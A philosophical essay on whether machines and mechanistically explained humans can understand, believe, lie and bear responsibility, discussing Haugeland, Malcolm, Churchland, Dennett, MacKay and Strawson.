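Unlike such a program, the historian has other things that matter to her, and some philosophers think this makes her understanding possible. John Haugeland, an American philosopher of mind, argued for this kind of view in a 1979 essay on whether computers could understand ordinary language. Lemelin (2025), in *Haugeland's understanding*, quotes his conclusion that "the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn".

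Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI* retells one of Haugeland's examples. A woman had a pet rat that followed her around a university campus. When a dog frightened it, it ran so far up the leg of her jeans that any movement might have crushed it. "Very sheepishly", she let down her jeans and pulled it out, and the passers-by applauded. A translator putting "sheepishly" into German has to choose among words that suggest being simple, stupid or bashful. Haugeland thought that only someone who saw how embarrassing the incident was could choose correctly. He also thought that people can understand embarrassment only if they have a sense of self that matters to them and that an awkward incident can threaten.

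Haugeland's claim has not held up well as a prediction about what computers would be able to do. Lemelin accepts that today's language models meet the kind of challenge that defeated the programs of Haugeland's time, but he thinks Haugeland was right about what makes understanding possible. In his view, caring changes what all of a machine's other abilities are, so we could not add it as an extra part to a machine that was otherwise just like one without understanding. He may be right, but then good translations no longer count for or against Haugeland's claim, and it needs other support.

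In *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, a 2006 interview with Costas Pagondiotis, Haugeland argues that nothing can be about the world unless it can be wrong about it, in a way that depends on the world. He takes science as his example. Scientists put their theories at risk, because their laws allow only some of the results an experiment might produce. When a result conflicts with a theory, they have to do something about it, and someone who "didn't give a damn" about such conflicts could not be a scientist. Sometimes they must also be prepared to give up the whole theory. Haugeland concludes that original intentionality, at least the kind we know in human beings, depends on people who can take responsibility in both these ways.

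The same is true of accusations. If the friend hears the letting agent's admission, shrugs, and goes on calling the landlord a liar, he is not serious about whether the landlord lied. So anyone who makes a real accusation has to care, in some sense, whether it is true. This sort of caring may not require feelings or a sense of self. A program could also treat the admission as a problem for its accusation, look for more evidence, and withdraw the accusation even if that set back its other aims.

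Haugeland was confident that no computational machine could take responsibility. People can refuse to follow a rule because of love, faith or conscience, he says, but a computer cannot refuse to run whatever program has the highest priority. One could reply that a person who refuses is merely obeying a higher-priority rule of her own, but he calls this reply "absurd, and even vile". That is not much of an argument against it, and his comparison of people with computers may be unfair. A language model's processor has to execute its code, but the model can still refuse what a user tells it to do. Similarly, a woman's brain cells have to follow the laws of chemistry when she refuses an order. If her refusal is still really hers, the fact that the processor must execute its code cannot by itself show that the machine takes no responsibility.

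*Does Artificial Intelligence Require Artificial Ego?* argues that Haugeland has not shown that one must simulate the processes behind a person's "ego involvement" to understand it. It adds that even if a machine did have to simulate them, it could do so without any ego involvement of its own. The first objection is plausible for particular feelings, since a man who is never embarrassed can learn what embarrasses other people and why. The second does less to show that machines can understand, because if Haugeland is right that understanding requires actually caring, a machine that only simulated caring would still not understand.

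A successful confidence trickster can understand the word "lie" without caring about honesty. He does not mind lying and may not even resent it when others lie to him. Yet he knows better than most people what counts as a lie, how a victim will react when she discovers one, and what excuse might persuade her to take back the accusation. Haugeland's defenders can point out that he still cares about money and about staying out of prison, and that this is why he follows his victims' beliefs so closely. A program might track those beliefs as closely because engineers had trained it to, with nothing to gain or lose. If Jonas is right that only creatures with needs have purposes of their own, the trickster and the program would differ deeply in why they keep track of lies. But it isn't obvious that the trickster would know anything about lying that the program did not.

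## Whether a theorist can call everyone an automaton

A psychology lecturer tells her students that human beings are automata. An hour later she accuses a colleague of lying about his data, which implies that he believed one thing and told people another. She presumably also thinks that her theory is true and that she has good reasons to accept it. But if automata have no beliefs and no reasons, she cannot accuse him of lying, and she has no reasons for her theory either. Several philosophers have argued that applying mechanism to everyone is self-defeating in this way.

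Whether they are right depends on which kind of mechanist the lecturer is. An eliminative mechanist thinks that people have no beliefs, intentions or reasons, just as burning wood contains no phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought escaped from it. A reconciling mechanist thinks that people do have beliefs and reasons, and that a complete physical account would explain how the brain realises them, as an account of a clock's gears explains how it keeps time. Both can say that physical causes fully explain what people do, with no mention of reasons, because an explanation can leave reasons out without denying that they exist.

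*How is mechanism conceivable?* starts from a related question, whether an account of behaviour in terms of nerves and body chemistry has to be mechanist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism*, the American philosopher W. V. Quine asked whether physicalism eliminates pain and anger or identifies them with states of the body, and he concluded that the distinction was unreal. But the distinction between eliminating and reconciling matters for the lecturer. If she is an eliminative mechanist, she has to withdraw her accusation, but if she is a reconciling one, she can look for evidence of what her colleague believed.

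### The theorist who leaves himself out

In the 1953 essay in which he denied that a torpedo has purposes of its own, Jonas also complained that the cybernetician explains everybody's behaviour and thinking except his own. A cybernetician may say that feedback governs what other people do, but if asked why he studies feedback, he will probably answer that he wants to know the truth.

The American philosopher F. S. C. Northrop took part in the cyberneticians' conferences. In a 1948 article in *Science*, he used their work on nerve circuits and feedback to explain how ideas can affect behaviour and so give order to a society. He must have hoped that readers would accept this explanation because the evidence supported it, not only because his article had set off the right circuits in their brains.

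Northrop could have applied his theory to himself without contradiction, because his article contained ideas and he held that ideas have their effects through nerve circuits. Some theorists' habit of exempting themselves from their own theories, which annoyed Jonas, is therefore one that a reconciling mechanist can give up. An eliminative mechanist can't give it up, because she would then have to say that no one, herself included, ever accepts a theory for a reason.

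But Jonas's complaint reveals a gap even in the reconciling view. A false idea can spread through a society by the same circuits as a true one, and an efficient propagandist corrects his course by feedback just as an honest teacher does. To claim that his article was true, Northrop needed some account of what makes an idea true or a reason good, and the theory of feedback did not provide one.

### Complaints of pain and hidden morals

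In *On the Modern Mind* (1965), Polanyi turned the charge against behaviourism, which tries to describe people without referring to their minds. He cites the neuropsychologist Donald Hebb, who had urged scientists to assume that consciousness does not exist, even if this later proved false. Polanyi says that a behaviourist can observe only that a man complains of pain, not that he is in pain. On this account, medicine becomes a way of stopping complaints, and gagging a patient would do that faster than giving him morphine.

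A behaviourist can reply that complaints are only one sign of pain, since a gagged patient still sweats and flinches. But suppose an anaesthetist gives a patient a drug that paralyses him, forgets the one that should make him unconscious, and later gives him another that erases his memory of the operation. The patient feels every cut but never shows it. His pulse may race, but we care about that only because it is a sign that he is suffering. Polanyi is right that a purely behavioural vocabulary omits the purpose of medicine. Someone who thinks that the brain realises pain avoids this objection, because she can say that the patient was in pain and that the anaesthetist should have prevented it.

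Polanyi does not think that behaviourists believe their own doctrine. He compares them to Cosmas, a sixth-century merchant and traveller who became a monk and drew a map of the world in the shape of the Tabernacle of Moses. Cosmas would not have relied on that map to get to India. Polanyi also admits that an absurd assumption may do no harm in research, and that neurologists who study the nervous system as a machine may be right to ignore the absurdity. A scientist who leaves consciousness out of her descriptions only as a method doesn't deny that it exists, so she isn't refuting herself.

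Polanyi finds a similar division in sociology. A textbook of the time said that sociologists do not ask whether actions are good or bad but "seek merely to explain them". It explained cruelty to black Americans as scapegoating, whose function is to divert frustrations that might otherwise disrupt society. Polanyi argues that people who think they can explain an action without considering whether it is good must assume that moral motives played no part in it. When he protested, people assured him that the sociologists who taught this were principled men who supported noble causes.

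This argument is too hasty. A sociologist can explain why a woman refused to give up her seat on a segregated bus by citing her conviction that segregation was unjust. His explanation then depends on a moral motive, even if he doesn't consider whether she was right. Polanyi's objection is much stronger against a sociologist who explains everything by its function for society, because her conviction would then play no part in the explanation.

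The word "exploitation" enters Polanyi's essay through a different character, the morally indignant sceptic. He sees no grounds for moral authority, yet he denounces his society's morality as a mask for lust and exploitation. Polanyi calls this combination "moral inversion", and his main political example is Marxism-Leninism. The revolutionary is too sceptical to appeal to generosity or to an ideal society, so he says history works like a machine and will destroy capitalism without help from noble sentiments. Polanyi thinks moral passion drives him all the same. Because the revolutionary won't admit to having moral aims, he never has to ask whether they justify the cruelty of his methods.

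This is a persuasive diagnosis of some revolutionaries. It also describes what can go wrong when a writer calculates Marx's rate of exploitation, which is only a ratio, and relies on the word "exploitation" to convey condemnation. But the inconsistency comes from denying that there are moral reasons, not from thinking that events have causes. A mechanist who openly says that employers wrong their workers, and explains why, is not guilty of this inversion.

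### The man on the ladder

Norman Malcolm, an American philosopher who had studied with Wittgenstein, gave the most careful version of the charge. Malcolm (1968), in *The Conceivability of Mechanism*, imagines a theory that could explain and predict every movement of a human body, apart from those that outside forces cause, from the states of its nervous system. The theory does not mention desires or intentions. He then considers a man whose hat has blown onto a roof and who climbs a ladder to get it back. The argument goes roughly like this:

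1. If mechanism is true, states of the man's nervous system are sufficient to cause his movements up the ladder.
2. If they are sufficient, he would have moved in exactly the same way even if he had not intended to climb.
3. Therefore, his intention does not explain his movements, and the same is true of every movement that anyone makes.
4. Nobody could have intentions that never had any effect on what people did.
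5. Therefore, if mechanism is true, nobody has intentions.
6. To assert something, a person must utter a sentence intentionally.
7. Therefore, if mechanism is true, nobody can assert anything, including that mechanism is true.

Malcolm supports the fourth step with an everyday principle. If a man wants his hat back, believes that he must climb a ladder to get it, and nothing stops or deters him, he will climb. If he had a ladder, no fear of heights and no other reason to hold back, but still stayed on the ground, we would conclude that he wasn't really trying to get his hat. Malcolm thinks the principle is true because of what "want" and "intend" mean, whereas a law about neurons could turn out to be false. Neuroscientists could therefore never disprove the principle, and at most could show that it applies to nobody.

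Malcolm argues that it is absurd to assert mechanism, but he does not say that the theory contradicts itself. He grants that the universe might have contained only organisms that fitted it. He compares asserting mechanism with saying "I am unconscious", which I can't sensibly assert, although a doctor can assert the same thing about me. Nobody can take the doctor's position with mechanism, because anybody who asserted it would be a counterexample to it. A mechanist could escape by claiming that the theory is true of everyone except himself, which Malcolm calls a form of solipsism. Jonas accused the cyberneticians of making this exception for themselves.

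He adds that saying something for a reason means saying it intentionally. If mechanism ruled out intentions, the mechanist could not have rational grounds for his theory. By the same reasoning, the lecturer's colleague could not have lied, since lying requires asserting something.

The argument depends on the second step, which seems to be false if the brain realises intentions. The arrangement of a key's atoms, together with the push of a hand, is sufficient to turn a lock. It does not follow that a key of the wrong shape would also have turned it, because its atoms would have been in different places. Similarly, if some state of the man's nervous system realised his intention to climb, then without the intention his nervous system would have been in a different state, and he would probably have stayed on the ground.

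Malcolm saw that a mechanist might identify the intention with a brain state. He answered that it makes no sense to look for an intention's location in the brain, and that nobody had explained how having an intention could be the same property as being in a certain neural state. A reconciling mechanist doesn't need that identity, only the weaker claim that the man could not have lacked the intention if all the physical facts about him, his past and his surroundings had been the same.

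Malcolm could still ask why anyone should believe this. We can see how the shape of a key follows from the positions of its atoms, but we can't yet see how an intention to fetch a hat follows from facts about neurons. Millikan and other supporters of teleosemantics have tried to explain how physical facts could give a state its content, but their theories remain in dispute. The comparison with the key therefore shows only that Malcolm has not proved his conclusion, not that reasons and mechanism are compatible. In a postscript, Malcolm admits that he has not really ruled out that the same movements could have both a complete neural explanation and a complete explanation by purposes.

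Another of his examples probably makes the two seem more opposed than they are. A small boy drops a ball and runs after it. Malcolm supposes that a technician can predict every movement of the boy's limbs without considering where the ball is, or can even control the movements by altering his nervous system. If this happened often enough, Malcolm thinks, we would stop seeing other people as creatures with desires. But predicting the boy's movements is very different from controlling them. Normally, light from the ball affects the boy's brain, so if the ball bounced to the left, he would turn left. A technician who only predicted his movements would have to take account of these effects, even if she never used the word "ball". If she controlled him, he would run wherever she sent him, regardless of where the ball went. We would then have a good reason to deny that he was chasing the ball,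 but a complete science of the brain would not give us that reason.

### Must the mechanist be dead?

An eliminative mechanist accepts that nobody has intentions or beliefs, so she needs a different reply. In *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, Paul Churchland (1981) argues that our everyday talk of beliefs and desires is a theory of how people work, and that neuroscientists may one day replace it. He considers the objection that this claim would be meaningless noise unless it expressed a belief and an intention to communicate. He replies that the objection assumes a theory on which the meaning of a sentence depends on beliefs, and that he could reject this theory along with the beliefs.

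He illustrates the point with an analogy from Patricia Churchland. In the seventeenth century, many people thought that living things differed from dead ones by containing a substance called vital spirit. Suppose somebody denied that vital spirit existed. A vitalist might answer that the speaker would then have no vital spirit and so must be dead, and that a dead man's noises mean nothing. This is a bad argument, because the speaker is claiming that people can be alive without vital spirit.

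The analogy shows that the mere fact that someone has stated eliminative mechanism does not refute it. But the opponent of vital spirit accepted that he was alive, and biologists later explained how he could be alive without vital spirit. An eliminative mechanist needs a similar explanation of how a sentence can have a meaning, and how evidence can support it, in a world without beliefs.

Churchland's suggestions about what could replace sentences are admittedly speculative. A spoken sentence may be a flattened image of a much richer brain state, as a shadow is of a solid object. People might learn a more powerful system of expressions that are neither true nor false, or they might link their brains directly. The cable between the two halves of a human brain has about 200 million fibres. If each fibre carried only one on-or-off signal a second, the cable would transmit 200 million bits a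 second, compared with fewer than 500 for spoken English. Libraries might then contain recordings of neural activity instead of books. These suggestions make life without sentences easier to imagine, but they do not explain what would make one recording better evidence than another.

Philosophers disagree about whether the charge of self-defeat succeeds. Tümkaya thinks that eliminative materialism survives most criticisms. Lycan, who argues against it, makes clear that his own case does not rely on what he calls "cognitive suicide" arguments. This caution seems wise, since the demand for a better account of meaning is reasonable even if the charge of self-defeat fails.

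The lecturer could therefore be an eliminative mechanist and still speak, but she would have to give up her accusation of lying. Nobody can speak against his beliefs if he has none, and a system whose expressions are neither true nor false contains no false statements. People with linked brains might still mislead one another, much as fireflies do, and they might invent a word for it, but that word would not mean what "liar" means now.

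### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett's 1973 essay "Mechanism and Responsibility", reprinted in *Brainstorms* (1981), is partly a reply to Malcolm and defends the reconciling view. Dennett starts with a chess-playing computer whose opponent has just attacked its queen with a bishop. The opponent could try to predict the computer's next move in three ways.

- From the **physical stance**, he would trace the effects of the electrical input through every part of the machine until it printed a move. This would work in principle, but no human being could finish the calculation.
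- From the **design stance**, he would read the program and work out what it instructs the machine to do in this position. His prediction would be correct as long as nothing broke.
- From the **intentional stance**, he would treat the computer as a rational player that knows the position and wants to win. If the queen has only one safe square and the computer has nothing better to do, he would expect the queen to go there.

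All three methods may predict the same move, so the success of one is not evidence against the others. Dennett calls anything we can usefully predict from the intentional stance an "intentional system". He noticed that the designers of self-improving programs already had to take this stance when playing against their own machines, because they could no longer follow the details.

According to Dennett, physical causes seem to exclude reasons because we mostly use the physical stance when something has gone wrong, for instance when a computer has water in it, and so we come to associate physical explanations with failure. In his example, someone asks whether a desk calculator will give 108 for 18 times 6, and we can work it out on paper and say yes. If they add that they have just dropped it, we have to examine its parts. But the parts of a working calculator also cause it to display 108, and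 the answer is still correct even though the calculator had to display it.

This bears on an older version of the charge, which the biologist J. B. S. Haldane stated and C. S. Lewis repeated. If the motions of atoms in my brain wholly determine my thinking, Haldane wrote, "I have no reason to suppose that my beliefs are true." Martyn Cundy raised this argument in a written comment on a paper that the British physicist Donald MacKay had presented in London in November 1952, about machines that behave as if they had minds. In the published version, *From Mechanism to Mind* (1953), MacKay compares a person to an algebra problem on a page. A description of the ink can cover everything on the page without mentioning algebra, and a description of the algebra need not mention ink, but the two descriptions do not compete. We have to use algebra to find out whether the conclusion follows, and it would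 be silly to reject the conclusion because ink or chalk made it appear.

MacKay calls such descriptions complementary, and he applies the same idea to responsibility. If I chose to do something, an account of the causes in my brain just describes my choice in different terms. We should therefore judge whether I am responsible by asking whether the act resulted from a decision, not whether it had a physical cause.

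This is a good answer to Haldane, since an argument can be valid whatever causes someone to write it down. But it is easy to call two descriptions complementary when they conflict. The chairman of the meeting, the chemist Charles Coulson, borrowed an example from Max Planck in which Caesar felt free to cross the Rubicon or not, while a good historian shows that his decision was inevitable. Coulson said that both were correct. They may be if "free" means that Caesar acted on his own judgement, but not if it means that nothing had settled what he would do. Another speaker asked how we can tell whether two descriptions are complementary, and MacKay agreed that this was the real problem.

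Dennett offers a partial test, which is whether a cause affects someone as information or by a kind of short circuit. If I creep up behind you and shout "Flinch, please!" in your ear, you will flinch, but not because I asked you to. An argument also affects you physically, by making your eardrums vibrate, but its effect depends on what it means to you and what else you believe. Dennett rejects the claim that we can argue against a person's reasons but not against a chain of causes, because hearing an argument is itself a cause and might have changed what the person did.

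The lecturer could use this test on her colleague. If he would have reported different figures had he expected someone to check them, his false report was sensitive to reasons, even though every step of it had a cause in his brain. If a seizure made him type random numbers, no reason would have changed them, and he did not lie.

Interference with a person's beliefs is a harder case. Dennett imagines a surgeon trying to make a man called Tom believe he has an older brother in Cleveland. At a party, Tom mentions this brother, and someone asks for the brother's name. In one version, Tom is baffled, remembers that he was an only child and gives up the idea. In another, he insists that he is an only child *and* has an older brother, and he has lost too much of his reason for us to hold him responsible. In a third, the surgeon has also given him matching memories, so he answers "Sam" and tells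 stories about their childhood. He has then said something false, but he isn't lying. Whether he is a fool for acting on this belief depends, as it would for anyone, on whether reasonable care would have uncovered the mistake.

Malcolm's supporters may feel that the intentional stance makes it too easy to count as having beliefs. Dennett says we can adopt it towards a machine without settling whether the machine "really" has beliefs, so its success does not show that people really have intentions if mechanism is true. Dennett would probably deny that there is any deeper fact, as he did about what his coin machine detects. But a reconciling mechanist can disagree with him about this and still use his examples to show that physical causes and reasons don't exclude each other, relying on some other theory to explain what makes a state a belief.

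Even real beliefs would not be enough to justify blame. A hunter may predict a tiger's movements by considering what it can see and what it wants, without thinking that either owes the other anything. Dennett therefore distinguishes a "personal stance", which adds a moral commitment to the intentional stance. In *Did HAL Commit Murder?*, Dennett (1996) credits chess computers with skeletal versions of beliefs and desires. But a machine whose whole world is the chessboard cannot conceive of cheating, so there is nothing to blame it for.

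### Blame without a theory of causes

P. F. Strawson, an Oxford philosopher, examined blame more closely in his 1962 lecture *Freedom and Resentment*. If someone treads on your hand by accident, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of malice, but you will resent it only if he meant it. Strawson calls resentment, gratitude and forgiveness reactive attitudes because they are reactions to the good or ill will people show us. We can also take an "objective" attitude to someone and treat him as a case to manage or cure. In a passage Dennett quotes, Strawson says we may then fight him but "cannot quarrel with him".

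If someone treads on your hand, you may stop resenting them when you learn that they did not see it, that somebody pushed them, or that they are a small child or delirious. Strawson argues that discovering that all actions have causes would not make any of these excuses apply to everybody. Some people would still see the hand and others would not. A complete theory of the brain might explain how a malicious man became malicious, but it would not show that he trod on your hand by accident.

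He also thinks that we could not give up the reactive attitudes altogether, whatever theory we accepted. He compares our commitment to them with our commitment to learning from past experience, which he calls "original, natural, non-rational (not irrational)". This is the weaker part of his case, because people may be unable to stop doing something unfair. They readily resent scapegoats, for example. His account of excuses is more useful, since it also lets us criticise such resentment on the ground that the scapegoat did not do what people blame him for.

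A critic might object that everyone is excused because nobody chooses the character and upbringing that lead them to act maliciously. Perhaps so, but this objection has little to do with whether people are automata, because if they had immaterial souls, they would not have chosen those either.

Strawson's argument supports the reconciling mechanist, who thinks that people see, know and intend things, but not the eliminative mechanist, who denies this. If nobody ever knew or intended anything, the excuses "he didn't know" and "he didn't mean to" would be true of everybody, and all blame would be inappropriate.

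Dennett accepts much of this but disagrees with Strawson about what it is to be detached. A chess player can study her opponent's reasons coldly, so treating someone as rational is not yet treating him as a fellow human being. Wiener's knaves likewise have no regard for the fools they study, but must work out what those fools believe and want. Dennett points out that even threats, bribes and tricks make use of a person's reason. He was more worried about hypnosis, subliminal advertising and drugs, because they make it practical to get results from people without using their reason. A man who buys cigarettes because of a false claim about his health has been lied to. If someone used a drug to make him buy them, that person would also have wronged him, but without needing to lie, and it would be unfair to call the buyer a fool.
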